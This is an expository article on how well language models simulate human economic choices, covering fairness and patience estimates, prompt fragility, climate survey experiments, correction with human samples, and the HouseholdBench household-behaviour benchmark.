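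In the dictator game, one player divides a pot of money and the other cannot punish a mean offer. Someone who cares only about money would keep everything, but many people give some away. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the standard way to describe this in 1999:

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here U is how good the outcome is for the player, x is the player's own payoff, and y is the other person's. The parameter α, often called envy, is how much U is reduced for each dollar the player is behind, and β, often called guilt, is how much it is reduced for each dollar the player is ahead.

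Giving away a dollar costs the giver a dollar but narrows the lead by two, so giving is worthwhile only if guilt is above 0.5. With $100 and guilt of 0.3, keeping everything is worth 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 70, and an equal split is worth 50. With guilt of 0.6, keeping everything is worth 40, so the player shares equally.

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from human studies and found averages of 0.47 for envy and 0.33 for guilt. People vary widely around these averages. Fehr and Schmidt's figures put guilt at 0.25 or less for 60 percent of people and at 0.6 for the other 40 percent, so most would keep everything and a large minority would share equally.

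Cook and colleagues described the game in three ways. The model advised "Player A", played as Player A, or divided the pot with the user. The table shows the average share offered by seven of the models, estimated for prompts that did not ask for reasons.

| Model | Advises Player A | Plays as Player A | Divides with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
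| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

Only the first column's prompt said that Player A wants as many points as possible, which can explain the low offers there. But the other two prompts describe the same game and state no goal, and Mistral Small 3.1 still offered almost three times as much in one as in the other. The size of the pot made almost no difference, which Cook and colleagues count as a sign of consistent preferences.

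To estimate envy and guilt, the researchers assumed that a model makes each possible offer with a probability proportional to exp(U / λ), where λ measures randomness, and searched for the values that best explained the offers. The paper reports the estimates as logarithms. Converted back, guilt was between 1.5 and 3.7 in eight of the nine models they could estimate, and 0.17 in the other, Llama 4 Maverick. They conclude that most models dislike inequality more than people do. Their comparison understates the gap. They use α and β the other way round from Fehr and Schmidt, and seem to have compared the models' guilt with a human figure of about 0.42, which is close to the average for envy in an earlier version of the meta-analysis.

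The direction of the estimates deserves more weight than their exact values. Any guilt above 0.5 leads to an equal split, so the difference between 1.5 and 3.7 reflects only how rarely a model departs from an equal split. Taken literally, a guilt above 1 would also mean that the model would destroy its own money just to reduce its lead.

The models may also have confused the game with the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. In the study's game, a refusal leaves the first player with the whole pot. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40 percent on the grounds that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent, which is a good reason in the ultimatum game. Gemma 3 made a similar mistake when it justified a selfish choice by saying it was betting that the other player would accept a small amount. The formula can still convert such answers into a number for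 guilt, but that number may reflect confusion between the two games rather than a preference for fairness.

### Disguises, personas and control vectors

A preference is *fragile* if choices change with wording that makes no economic difference. Cook and colleagues tested this by disguising the dictator game as other transactions with the same payoffs. In one, a landlord decides how far to cut a tenant's rent. In another, a currency trader decides how large a discount to give an institutional buyer.

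Both Llama 4 models offered the currency buyer nothing. Phi 4 gave away about half of a pot of money but cut the rent by only 6 to 16 percent, depending on the version. Gemma 3 gave away none of the pot and cut the rent by about 12 or 13 percent.

Whether these disguises count as irrelevant wording is debatable. The payoffs match, but a person could reasonably share a windfall with a stranger and give an institutional investor nothing, and experiments show that people are less generous toward more distant parties. It is therefore more troubling that none of the five models tested made a clearly different offer when the person buying leftover yen was a best friend instead of an acquaintance.

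Personas had little effect on most models' offers. Cook and colleagues used 60 detailed fictional Americans from a dataset published by the chipmaker Nvidia. The choice of persona explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but no more than 6 percent in any other model they tested this way. An accountant persona named Kathleen offered 45 percent and justified it in the language of her profession. The persona changed the explanation much more than the decision, so a researcher who read Kathleen's reasoning might see diversity that is missing from the offers.

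Changing the model's internal state worked better. A language model processes text in a series of steps, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The researchers ran pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" and "fair and equitable agent", and recorded the difference Δ between the two sets of numbers. They then added a multiple of this difference, called a *control vector*, while the model was answering:

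new output of step k = f(k)(output of step k − 1 + s × Δ)

Here f(k) is the calculation in step k, and s is the strength the researcher chooses. Positive values of s moved offers towards zero, and negative values moved them towards half. The vector came from the currency version of the game but also worked in the original, and at extreme settings it made even Gemma 3 share. Researchers can therefore adjust a model's offers, but they have no basis for choosing a particular value of s unless they already have human data to match.

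### Patience in a job search

Patience matters more than generosity in most economic policy because it affects saving, borrowing and how long people look for work. Economists measure it with a *discount factor* δ, the value today of a dollar received one period later. Cook and colleagues estimated it with a model of job search that John McCall published in 1970. In the model, an unemployed worker receives one wage offer each period and either takes that job permanently or collects a benefit and waits for the next offer. More patient workers hold out for a higher wage.

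Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, there is no benefit, and a job lasts for ever. A job at wage w is worth w / (1 − δ). At the lowest acceptable wage R, the worker is indifferent between taking the job and waiting:

R / (1 − δ) = δ × (1 + R²) / (2 × (1 − δ)), which gives R = (1 − √(1 − δ²)) / δ

The right-hand side is the average value of the next offer, including the option to refuse it, discounted by one period. The lowest acceptable wage is about 0.72 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 0.87 at 0.99. A researcher infers the discount factor from the lowest wage a simulated worker accepts, so a rewording that raises that wage from 0.72 to 0.87 raises the inferred discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99.

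That seemingly small change would lengthen the average search from 3.6 periods to 7.6. A benefit of 0.4 would lengthen the search by 1.3 periods at the lower discount factor and by 2.4 at the higher one. The rewording would therefore nearly double the estimated effect of the benefit on unemployment.

In the experiments, the average discount factors were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8, well below estimates for humans. Each period in the job-search version was a day, so with a discount factor of 0.8, $100 received in 30 days would be worth 12 cents now.

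The researchers again disguised the problem, this time as the sale of an asset that pays a dividend. The table shows the implied discount factors for five models under otherwise comparable conditions.

| Model | Selling an asset | Looking for a job |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Phi 4 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

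The same change of story made some models look far more patient and others far less patient. With the uniform offers above, Mistral Small 3.1's lowest acceptable wage would rise from 0.09 to 0.36, while OLMo 2's would fall from 0.74 to 0.23.

These figures include only the cases in which a discount factor could explain the answers. Nearly every model sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit it was already receiving. Phi 4 Reasoning, a version of Phi 4 trained further on mathematics and logic, had a clear threshold in 758 experiments, but only 324 of those thresholds fitted any discount factor. Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted almost every offer.

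The rest of the numbers probably do not measure patience. The model's task in the job-search prompt was to maximise its lifetime income, and a worker who followed that instruction would discount future pay only for the stated daily chance of dying. A lower discount factor is then a mistake rather than a preference, and it could also come from a rule of thumb. In the uniform example, a worker who accepts any offer above the average of 0.5, without thinking about the future, gets an implied discount factor of exactly 0.8.

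The risk of death provides another check, because a worker who may not live to see a better offer should settle for less. The threshold for accepting an offer showed no clear response to this risk in seven of the eight models, and in OLMo 2 it rose with the risk. A fall in the threshold could be hard to detect if the risks varied little, but the threshold should not rise.

Cook and colleagues suspect that training models to give satisfying answers quickly makes them impatient. Personas explained very little of any model's decisions here, including Gemma 3's. Control vectors changed Phi 4's discount factor over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but did not change Gemma 3's. A labour ministry could therefore adjust patience in some models but not others. Predictions about real unemployed workers, which *HouseholdBench* tests, would depend on which model the ministry picked.

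### Order and wording in other economic choices

Other researchers have found similar problems in larger and newer models. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between portfolios described by their expected return and risk. The models sensibly preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and they rarely made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But when the two portfolios were identical, GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite put nearly all the probability on one of the two labels.

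That bias does no harm when the options are the same. To see when it matters, Buchanan and Foster swapped the order of the options for seven open models and counted how often a model chose the same position both times, and therefore a different portfolio. This never happened when one portfolio was clearly better. It happened in 14 percent of cases when a higher return came with higher risk, and in 42 percent when the two were about equally attractive. Asking four models to reason before answering strengthened the position bias in all four.

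Buchanan and Foster find it somewhat reassuring that the order of the options matters only in close decisions. But close decisions are the important ones in policy simulation, because a slightly higher benefit or a slightly lower tax changes the behaviour only of people who were already near the borderline. The measured effect of the policy therefore comes from the cases in which order has the most influence.

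Adding a third portfolio worse than both others should also make no difference to the choice between the original two. GPT-4o's score on this test was about what a model would get if its odds of choosing between those two moved from 50–50 to 85–15.

Rewording changed the estimated attitude to risk, which Buchanan and Foster describe with

V = return − r × (return² + risk²)

where r is risk aversion and risk is the standard deviation of returns. Take a portfolio with a return of 5 percent and a risk of 10. With the original prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated r implies that it would need a return of 8.1 percent to accept twice the risk. With the same information in a compact list, it would need 5.05 percent, which is almost no compensation. This small model's choices depended only weakly on the numbers in the first place. For the larger Gemma 4 31B, the required return stayed between 6.4 and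 6.6 percent in all three wordings tested, so severe fragility is not universal.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that a model that always chooses the first option is indifferent between the options and picks one only because the prompt forces a choice. It finds that averaging over both orders predicts other choices better, and that order effects become rarer as models grow. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which infers what models would pay for different features, likewise found less order bias in larger models, though some remained. The indifference explanation fits Buchanan and Foster's results well, and averaging is an easy remedy because two options have only two orders. Wording is harder to deal with because a question can be phrased in any number of ways, and nobody knows which phrasings belong in the average. Including the sentence about the typical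 wage in Horton's hiring experiment was one such choice of wording.

### Whether people are any steadier

Human preferences are unstable too. Nunnari and Pozzi found that estimates of guilt and envy depend on the experimental task and on who takes part. About 40 percent of the envy estimates were zero or negative. People also respond to *framing*. They tend to choose a safe option more often when it is described in terms of lives saved than lives lost. A simulation that ignored framing effects would poorly predict how the public would react to a tax described as a penalty instead of a lost discount.

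A simulated public therefore needs to be unstable in the way people are. For both people and models, a researcher can calculate

wording effect = average choice with wording B − average choice with wording A

and check whether the two effects have the same direction and size. If a new leaflet raises enrolment in a pension scheme by 5 points among people and by 5 points in the simulation, the model's sensitivity is useful. If the simulated effect is 40 points, or −5, the ministry could choose the wrong leaflet.

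Existing comparisons give inconsistent results. According to *CogBias* (2026), earlier work found that framing effects in models were comparable to those in people, and sometimes larger in models trained to follow instructions. In Bose's experiments, the human effect was about 50 points, while gpt-oss-120B showed almost none when the prompt did not name the experiment. With one persona, the effect reversed when the prompt named the experiment and the scenario had new content. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models could read extra information before choosing, but two still had gaps of 28 to 66 points between the wordings. The same paper cites a 2026 finding that reasoning models are largely insensitive to framing. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) found that the order of answers had a much larger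 effect on an early GPT model than is typical in people.

A single correction would not fix errors that go in different directions. Fine-tuning offers more control. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards a risk aversion of 0.0045 and then measured 0.00456 on choices the model had not seen. The fine-tuned model also showed much less position bias. But they chose the target themselves, whereas a policy institution would have to base its target on people.

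The best evidence for using language models as agents comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, a 2026 working paper in which GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can achieve this by always giving the majority answer, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. It is more impressive that the model's choices implied values for several features of a life that were similar to those implied by people's choices. A pension ministry could use such values as a starting point, then check whether they hold when it describes the same lives in different words.

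## Realistic answers and wrong treatment effects in climate experiments

The best evidence that language models can predict treatment effects comes from a study that Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer published in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of respondents along with each experiment's messages and questions, and compared the simulated answers across conditions to predict each effect.

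The predictions tracked the real effects closely. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalyses the data and reports a correlation of 0.81 across the 156 comparisons about which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. Memorisation probably doesn't explain this, because the correlation stayed high for experiments still unpublished at the model's training cut-off. An earlier working paper on largely the same experiments, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies. Correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 very large studies, but still comparable to those of experts' pooled forecasts.

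GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of an effect. The economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the study that GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones. Simulated households in *HouseholdBench* also overstate spending responses. Suppose a tax office can send a $3 reminder letter to people who each owe $100. If the simulation predicts that four more people in every hundred will pay, each letter should bring in $4 on average, so sending it looks worthwhile. If the real effect is half as large, each letter brings in $2 and the office loses $1. The office could still use the simulation to choose between several letters, since GPT-4 was often good at ranking treatments. Bickley adds that combining its predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

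### Competing with a forecast of no effect

Correlations miss this kind of exaggeration, as they do with the gaps between groups in synthetic surveys. Shao and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4 with the simplest possible rival, a forecast that no treatment has any effect. One of their measures is

skill = 1 − Σ (predicted effect − real effect)² / Σ (real effect)²

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, and a forecast of no effect scores 0. If every predicted effect were twice the real one, each error would be as large as the real effect and the score would also be 0. GPT-4 scored 0.10. When Shao and colleagues rescaled its predictions for each experiment by a factor estimated from the other experiments, the score rose to 0.66. The predictions therefore contain a good deal of information about the real effects, but researchers need results from similar human experiments to rescale them.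 A factor estimated from American survey experiments may not be right for predictions about a tax cut.

Shao and colleagues also counted how often a prediction matched the human result. A prediction matched if the data could rule out a gap of 0.2 standard deviations or more, which is 5 points on a scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25. GPT-4 matched in 58 of the 156 comparisons, while the forecast of no effect matched in 72. Many real effects are small, so predicting no effect is often nearly right. In 42 of GPT-4's 58 matches, the forecast of no effect also matched. The other 16 are better evidence that GPT-4 can predict how people respond, because a simulation with the same amount of noise but no real response would have produced fewer than two such matches.

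### Eleven interventions in 62 countries

Researchers cannot check a predicted effect directly when nobody has run the experiment, so they usually check whether the simulated answers resemble real ones, a property called *statistical realism*. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether simulations that give realistic answers also predict effects accurately.

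They used a climate experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 interventions or none. One intervention told people that 99 percent of climate scientists agree that human activity is the main cause of global warming. Another had people write a letter to a child who would read it in 25 years. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action. Participants could have up to eight trees planted by working through an online task, and the number of trees was the measure of action.

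Li and Ji simulated every participant with three language models. Each prompt gave the person's age, gender, country, education, household goods, political views and a few other details, then the text of any intervention they had received. For comparison, Li and Ji used the same personal details to fit a linear regression and LASSO, a variant that drops weak predictors. The table shows average errors on a scale from 0 to 100. LASSO's errors were close to those of the linear regression.

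| Error in | Linear regression | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 23.0 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 26.1 |
| All treatment effects | 4.4 | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| Effects on belief | 3.0 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Effects on policy support | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Effects on action | 7.2 | 14.5 | 16.4 | 8.4 |

The language models' answers were almost as close to people's as the regression's were, but their errors in treatment effects were about twice as large as the regression's. Realistic answers were also a poor guide to which countries had reliable estimates of treatment effects. The correlation between errors in the answers and errors in the effects was only 0.10, and only three of the ten countries where GPT-4o-mini's answers were most realistic were among the ten where its effects were most accurate.

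The comparison favored the regressions, because Li and Ji fitted them to the experiment's human outcomes, which the language models did not see. The paper gives two different descriptions of the fitting. The methods section describes a separate regression for each intervention, which would have captured the intervention's effect from the people who received it. The supplementary table instead describes regressions on personal details, fitted to all 12 groups together. If those had no variable for the intervention, they would have predicted almost no effect from any intervention, and the language models did twice as badly as a forecast of no effect. Either way, the regressions could not have predicted the effect of an intervention nobody had tried.

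Some of the error also comes from the human experiment, which measured effects imprecisely because the average country had only about 80 people in each group. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, even a perfect forecast of the true effect would miss the measured effect by about 2.5 points on average. This imprecision could explain most of the regression's error on belief, but not the language models' errors of 6.5 to 12.5 points.

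### Choosing the most realistic prompt

A simulation with more realistic answers can estimate a treatment effect less accurately, as in this invented example. The figures are average support for a climate policy.

| | No message | Message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60 | 63 | +3 |
| Simulation A | 58 | 65 | +7 |
| Simulation B | 50 | 53 | +3 |

Simulation A is only 2 points off in each group and simulation B is 10 points off, so anyone judging by realism would choose A. But the effect depends on the difference between the two errors:

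error in effect = error with message − error without message

For A this is 2 − (−2) = 4 points, which more than doubles the real effect, because the two small errors have opposite signs and add up. For B it is −10 − (−10) = 0, because the two larger errors are equal and cancel out.

Li and Ji found this problem when they tried to improve their prompts. They tested five alternative prompts on 5,093 people from the group that received no intervention, as a researcher would have to do before a policy exists. They kept two. One added the real answers of six similar people from the same country. The other had the model work out the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before answering, following a psychological theory of environmental behaviour.

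All three models gave their most realistic answers when the prompt included the six examples, but the effect estimates got worse in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For action, Gemini's error rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points and Claude's from 8.4 to 44.2. This is surprising because the examples for a person who had received an intervention came from others who had also received it, so the prompt contained some information about its effect. Li and Ji do not isolate the cause. The prompt based on psychological theory reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall, but its answers were not consistently more realistic than the plain prompt's.

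Two further climate experiments gave milder versions of this result. In one, covering 12 countries, the six examples reduced the error in treatment effects from 26.5 to 19.3 points. The theory-based prompt reduced it to 4.3, though its answers were the least realistic of the three. In the other, covering 27 countries, the prompts barely differed, and the language models did about as well as the regressions. Greater realism therefore does not always make the effects less accurate, but in all three experiments the prompt with the most realistic answers was not the one with the most accurate effects.

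### Simulated people who act on their beliefs

Among the real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and the number of trees they earned was 0.11, so belief accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in trees earned. Among the participants simulated by GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was 0.39 with the plain prompt and 0.75 with the theory-based one, so belief accounted for 15 and 56 percent of the variation. The model produced these stronger correlations even though Li and Ji collected the answers on belief and action in separate runs.

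A simulation with this fault would mislead an energy ministry planning a home insulation campaign. A leaflet might convince many homeowners that insulation is worthwhile, but they might still not hire a builder because they lack the money or never get round to it. If the simulated homeowners act on their beliefs, the ministry would expect a surge of installations.

Li and Ji then changed the interventions. When they reversed a message's argument, for example to say that natural cycles cause most of the warming, GPT-4o-mini's estimated effects on belief and policy support generally fell, as they should. Its estimated effects on action showed no consistent pattern. The researchers also told the model that behaviour often changes less, and more slowly, than opinion. This reduced the error in the estimated effects on action by 2 points for the message about scientific consensus, made almost no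 difference for one about changing social norms, and increased the error by 8 points for an exercise in which people wrote to themselves from the future.

As Li and Ji acknowledge, the link between belief and action cannot be the whole explanation, because the theory-based prompt produced both the strongest link and the most accurate effects. They suggest that the models do not capture how a particular intervention leads people to act, and that the models do better with appeals to social norms, which people often write about, than with exercises that rely on personal experience.

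### Newer models and models trained on the trial

Li and Ji used small, cheap versions of three models, all now dated, and their experiments were all about climate. Shao and colleagues tested a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two published climate experiments. In one, researchers told Americans that 79 percent of their fellow citizens think people should try to fight global warming. In the other, people in 11 countries saw a similar figure for their own country.

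Claude did not exaggerate effects as GPT-4 had, and the results ruled out an average overstatement of more than 0.08 standard deviations. Claude also reproduced the direction in which the human effect varied with how far people had misjudged public opinion beforehand. Its predictions for people's intentions, such as whether they planned to discuss climate change, passed three of the four tests of whether they matched the human results, but a forecast of no effect would have passed all four. On beliefs about what other people think, which the figures should change most directly, the simulated shift was 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 in the human data. Halving Claude's predicted effects, a correction based on GPT-4's record, would have made this estimate worse, so a correction factor for one model may not work for another.

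*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to economic policy because its trials included cash payments and used official records to measure what people did. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised first-dose COVID-19 vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants held out to test the models. The researchers fine-tuned four open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on related vaccination trials and surveys. These models estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o estimated 4.2 points without fine-tuning, but the trial's results were already public when OpenAI trained the model.

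Batistoni and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on a pilot sample containing a fifth of the trial's participants. The models then matched the vaccination rate in most groups to within sampling error, but they estimated the effect of the payment at only 1.6 to 2.8 points. The effect in the pilot was 1.6 points, so the models had mostly learned the pilot's chance error. Across all five Swedish treatments, their typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 points for a forecast of no effect. Chance variation in the human results alone could produce an error of up to 3.5 points, so this trial could not show whether the models had learned anything about the treatments.

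These models did predict fairly well which Swedes would get vaccinated, because the questionnaire had asked about attitudes to vaccines. But treatment effects barely change the standard score for individual predictions. Batistoni and colleagues calculate that a 5-point effect changes it by only about 0.002.

### Correcting the answers with a human sample

Better prompts and newer models may reduce these errors, but researchers still need human data to measure the error that remains. In *Large Language Models*, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan propose collecting a small human sample, measuring the model's error on it, and subtracting that error from the result for the full synthetic sample. In applications to finance and political economy, they show that the choice of model and the wording of the prompt can change the size and even the sign of an estimate made without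 such a sample.

Suppose a finance ministry uses a language model to generate 10,000 synthetic respondents, and 62 percent of them support a new fuel tax. The ministry then surveys 500 real people and has the model predict their answers from their profiles. The model overstates their support by 7 percentage points.

corrected support = 62 − 7 = 55 percent

The 10,000 answers alone would give a 95 percent range of about 61 to 63 percent, which excludes the corrected figure of 55 percent. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, recommends using human data to limit how many synthetic answers count towards precision. In this example, the range would reach 55 percent only if the ministry counted about 185 answers or fewer.

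The precision of the corrected figure depends mainly on the 500 people. If the model's answers are unrelated to those of the people it copies, subtracting the error adds noise, and the corrected figure is less precise than the human survey alone. A refined version of the method avoids this by giving uninformative answers less weight. Its variance is approximately

variance = (p(1 − p) / n) × (1 − ρ² × N / (N + n))

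where p is the true share in favour, n is the number of real people, N is the number of synthetic respondents, and ρ is the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions for them. The first factor is the variance of an ordinary survey of n people. The table applies the formula to the ministry's survey.

| Correlation ρ | Standard error, in points | Equivalent number of real people |
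|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 500 |
| 0.07 | 2.2 | 502 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 656 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 1,280 |

The Bank of England economists found a correlation of 0.07 for inflation expectations five years ahead. At that correlation, the 10,000 synthetic respondents add the equivalent of two people to the sample. At a correlation of 0.5, they would bring the equivalent sample to 656, and generating an unlimited number would raise it only to 667.

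The gain therefore depends on how predictable people's answers are. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) finds that census-style details generally predict health outcomes better than they predict political and social attitudes, which a ministry testing a fuel tax would want to measure. In the Swedish trial, Batistoni and colleagues gained up to 15 percent in precision from a correction of this kind, equivalent to adding about 250 participants to the original 1,657. An ordinary regression on four questions about vaccine attitudes came within 3 percentage points of that gain, so most of the benefit came from the questionnaire. Batistoni and colleagues found no such benefit in a similar trial in Ghana, which had not recorded attitudes.

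### When nobody has lived under the policy

Correcting a treatment effect takes more human data than correcting a percentage. The ministry would have to measure the model's error both with and without the policy, because the error in the effect is the difference between the two. With its 500 people split into two groups of 250, the effect measured from them alone would have a standard error of 4.4 points. Even with a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be 2.8 points, about as large as many of the effects it might hope to find. In Batistoni and colleagues' pilot in Ghana, which covered ten or eleven villages for each treatment, the larger cash payment reduced vaccination by 6.9 points, but among the remaining participants it raised vaccination by 11.2 points.

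For a policy nobody has tried, the second group does not exist. A survey under the current fuel tax can show that the model overstates support or driving by 7 points. If the error is also 7 points under a higher tax, it cancels out, and the simulated effect is correct without adjustment. If the error grows to 12 points, the simulated effect is off by 5 points, and the survey cannot reveal this.

Li and Ji suggest calibrating against past experiments with a similar logic, or running a small pilot or a survey in which real people respond to a described scenario. A survey would be quick, but the ministry would be correcting the simulation towards what drivers say they would do about a higher tax. The climate experiment shows that people's views can reveal little about their actions. A government could also introduce the tax in a few regions first and compare them with the rest of the country.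 This would measure the effect on real drivers, and the simulation could at best make that estimate somewhat more precise.

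## HouseholdBench and the size of household responses to policy

Most taxes and transfers take effect by changing how much families spend and work. In October 2026 Jin Huang, Diego Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues released *HouseholdBench*, which tests whether language models can predict these decisions. It covers more kinds of household behaviour than earlier tests and combines six US surveys with 21.7 million observations. The surveys include the Consumer Expenditure Survey, which records what households buy, and the Current Population Survey, which records who has a job.

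HouseholdBench turns the surveys into 32 prediction tasks. A typical prompt describes a real respondent's age, education, family and recent spending or work, then gives recent figures for growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. The model must predict what that person reported, which may be a dollar amount, a category such as "employed", or a set of probabilities. HouseholdBench tests 13 models on up to 200 observations per task.

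Eighteen of the tasks are *baseline tasks*, which involve predicting what a household will do next from its history, such as how much it will spend this quarter. The other 14 are *policy-response tasks*, which add a policy, a shock or an imagined change. Despite the name, only four of these involve real government policies, namely the 2001 tax rebates, the 2008 stimulus payments, the dates of Social Security payments and the length of unemployment benefits. Four more concern job losses, and another four are hypothetical questions, such as whether people would move house if they could keep their mortgage rate. The last two cover inflation expectations and the lowest wage a person would accept.

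### Beating a forecast of no change

The simplest baseline is a no-change forecast, which repeats the household's last reported figure or assumes that the household does not respond to the policy. A stronger baseline is *gradient-boosted trees*, a statistical method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers trained separate trees for each task on up to 400,000 observations, using the same information that the language models received as text.

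For dollar amounts and other numbers, the score is

relative error = Σ |forecast − actual| / Σ |no-change forecast − actual|

A forecast that scores below 1 beats the no-change forecast. One sample record describes a 66-year-old woman in the rural Midwest who spent $3,896, $5,464 and $4,994 in three successive quarters. In the next quarter she received a $600 stimulus payment and spent $3,802. The no-change forecast of $4,994 was $1,192 too high. Averaging her three earlier quarters gives a forecast of $4,785, which is $983 too high, so its relative error is 983 / 1,192 = 0.82.

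Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 performed best among the language models. Its relative error averaged 0.878 over the 18 numeric tasks, 12.2 percent better than predicting no change, and the improvement was slightly larger on policy responses, at 13.6 percent. The trees' overall relative error was 0.811. Across all 32 tasks, including those with categories and probabilities, the trees had an average rank of 3.4 and Fable 3.8, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a strong result for Fable, because the researchers had trained the trees on thousands of examples of each task and gave Fable none, and a ministry with a new policy has no such examples.

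The other models did less well than Fable. Six clearly beat the no-change forecast on the numeric tasks, five had error within 1 percent of the forecast's, and the smallest, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, had 30 percent more. No model beat the no-change forecast on the probability tasks, where respondents give, for example, their chance of losing their job. In the baseline versions of these tasks, 27 percent of respondents' answers exactly repeated their previous ones, but the models tended to predict a change.

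Memorisation does not seem to explain the good scores. Errors were about as large on data released after the models' training cut-offs as on earlier data, and one check used 454 observations released after Fable's cut-off in June 2026. Individual survey answers also probably appear in training text much less often than national statistics. But no such check is possible for the 2001 and 2008 payments, because economists had written about them for years before any of these models existed.

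The example of the woman in the Midwest also shows a limit of the policy-response scores. Averaging her past spending beat the no-change forecast by 18 percent without using the $600 payment. The rebate tasks score forecasts of a household's total spending, which a car repair or a holiday can change by far more than the payment does. A model can therefore do well by averaging past spending, even if it gets the effect of the payment wrong. To isolate that effect, a researcher would have to give the model the same household with and without the payment and compare the two forecasts. The benchmark does not report this comparison, so Fable's 13.6 percent improvement is not evidence that it estimates the effect of a rebate 13.6 percent more accurately.

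### Too much spending, too little movement

One task does cover the response itself, using a New York Fed survey question in which people imagine having 10 percent more income next year than they expect. They divide the gain among spending or donating, saving or investing, and paying off debt. The median household would spend or donate 5 percent of the gain, but Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted 30 to 40 percent. The models' overestimates were largest on policy-response tasks in general, and GPT-4 had similarly overestimated effects in survey experiments.

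Some of this gap may come from the prompt. Survey respondents had to divide the gain among three uses, but the prompt asked only how much of it the household would spend or donate, without mentioning saving or paying off debt. The omission could matter because *Introducing the SCE Household Spending Survey* (2019), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that people would use an average of 37 percent of the gain to pay off debt. HouseholdBench also describes the gain as permanent, but the prompt given to the models says only that income "changes unexpectedly next year". In standard theory, households spend most of a lasting rise in income but little of a temporary one.

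A model can overstate how much people would spend from an income gain and still score well on the task, because the task also asks about a 10 percent fall in income. On average, people said they would cover 75 percent of such a loss by cutting their spending. The no-change forecast of zero is close to most people's answers for a gain but far off for a loss. In the sample record, the respondent would spend 1 percent of a gain and cover 70 percent of a loss with spending cuts. A model that predicted 35 and 75 percent would be off by 34 and 5 points. If the two errors are simply added, the model's total error is 39 points, compared with 71 for the no-change forecast, so its relative error is 0.55.

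On employment, the models made the opposite mistake. In one task, they predict whether an unemployed person will have a job, still be unemployed or have left the labour force a month later. Half of the workers in the test were still unemployed, but the three leading models predicted this for 94 to 100 percent of all the workers. They did not identify any of the workers who left the labour force. GPT-6 Astra gave the most common answer in every case on five of the nine tasks with categorical answers.

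The form of the questions probably explains much of the difference between the two mistakes. A question with categories allows only one answer. Suppose a model gives each unemployed worker a 55 percent chance of still being unemployed next month, a 25 percent chance of finding a job and a 20 percent chance of leaving the labour force. The best single guess for each worker is "unemployed". If the model gives that answer for 1,000 workers, it forecasts that all 1,000 will stay unemployed, although its probabilities imply about 550.

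The spending question has no such default answer. The answer can be any number from 0 to 100, and the prompt draws attention to the extra income. At least half of real households answered 5 percent or less, although spending a third of the gain sounds reasonable for a household with more money. On the probability tasks, the models changed answers that people had repeated, so they do not always predict that households will stay the same.

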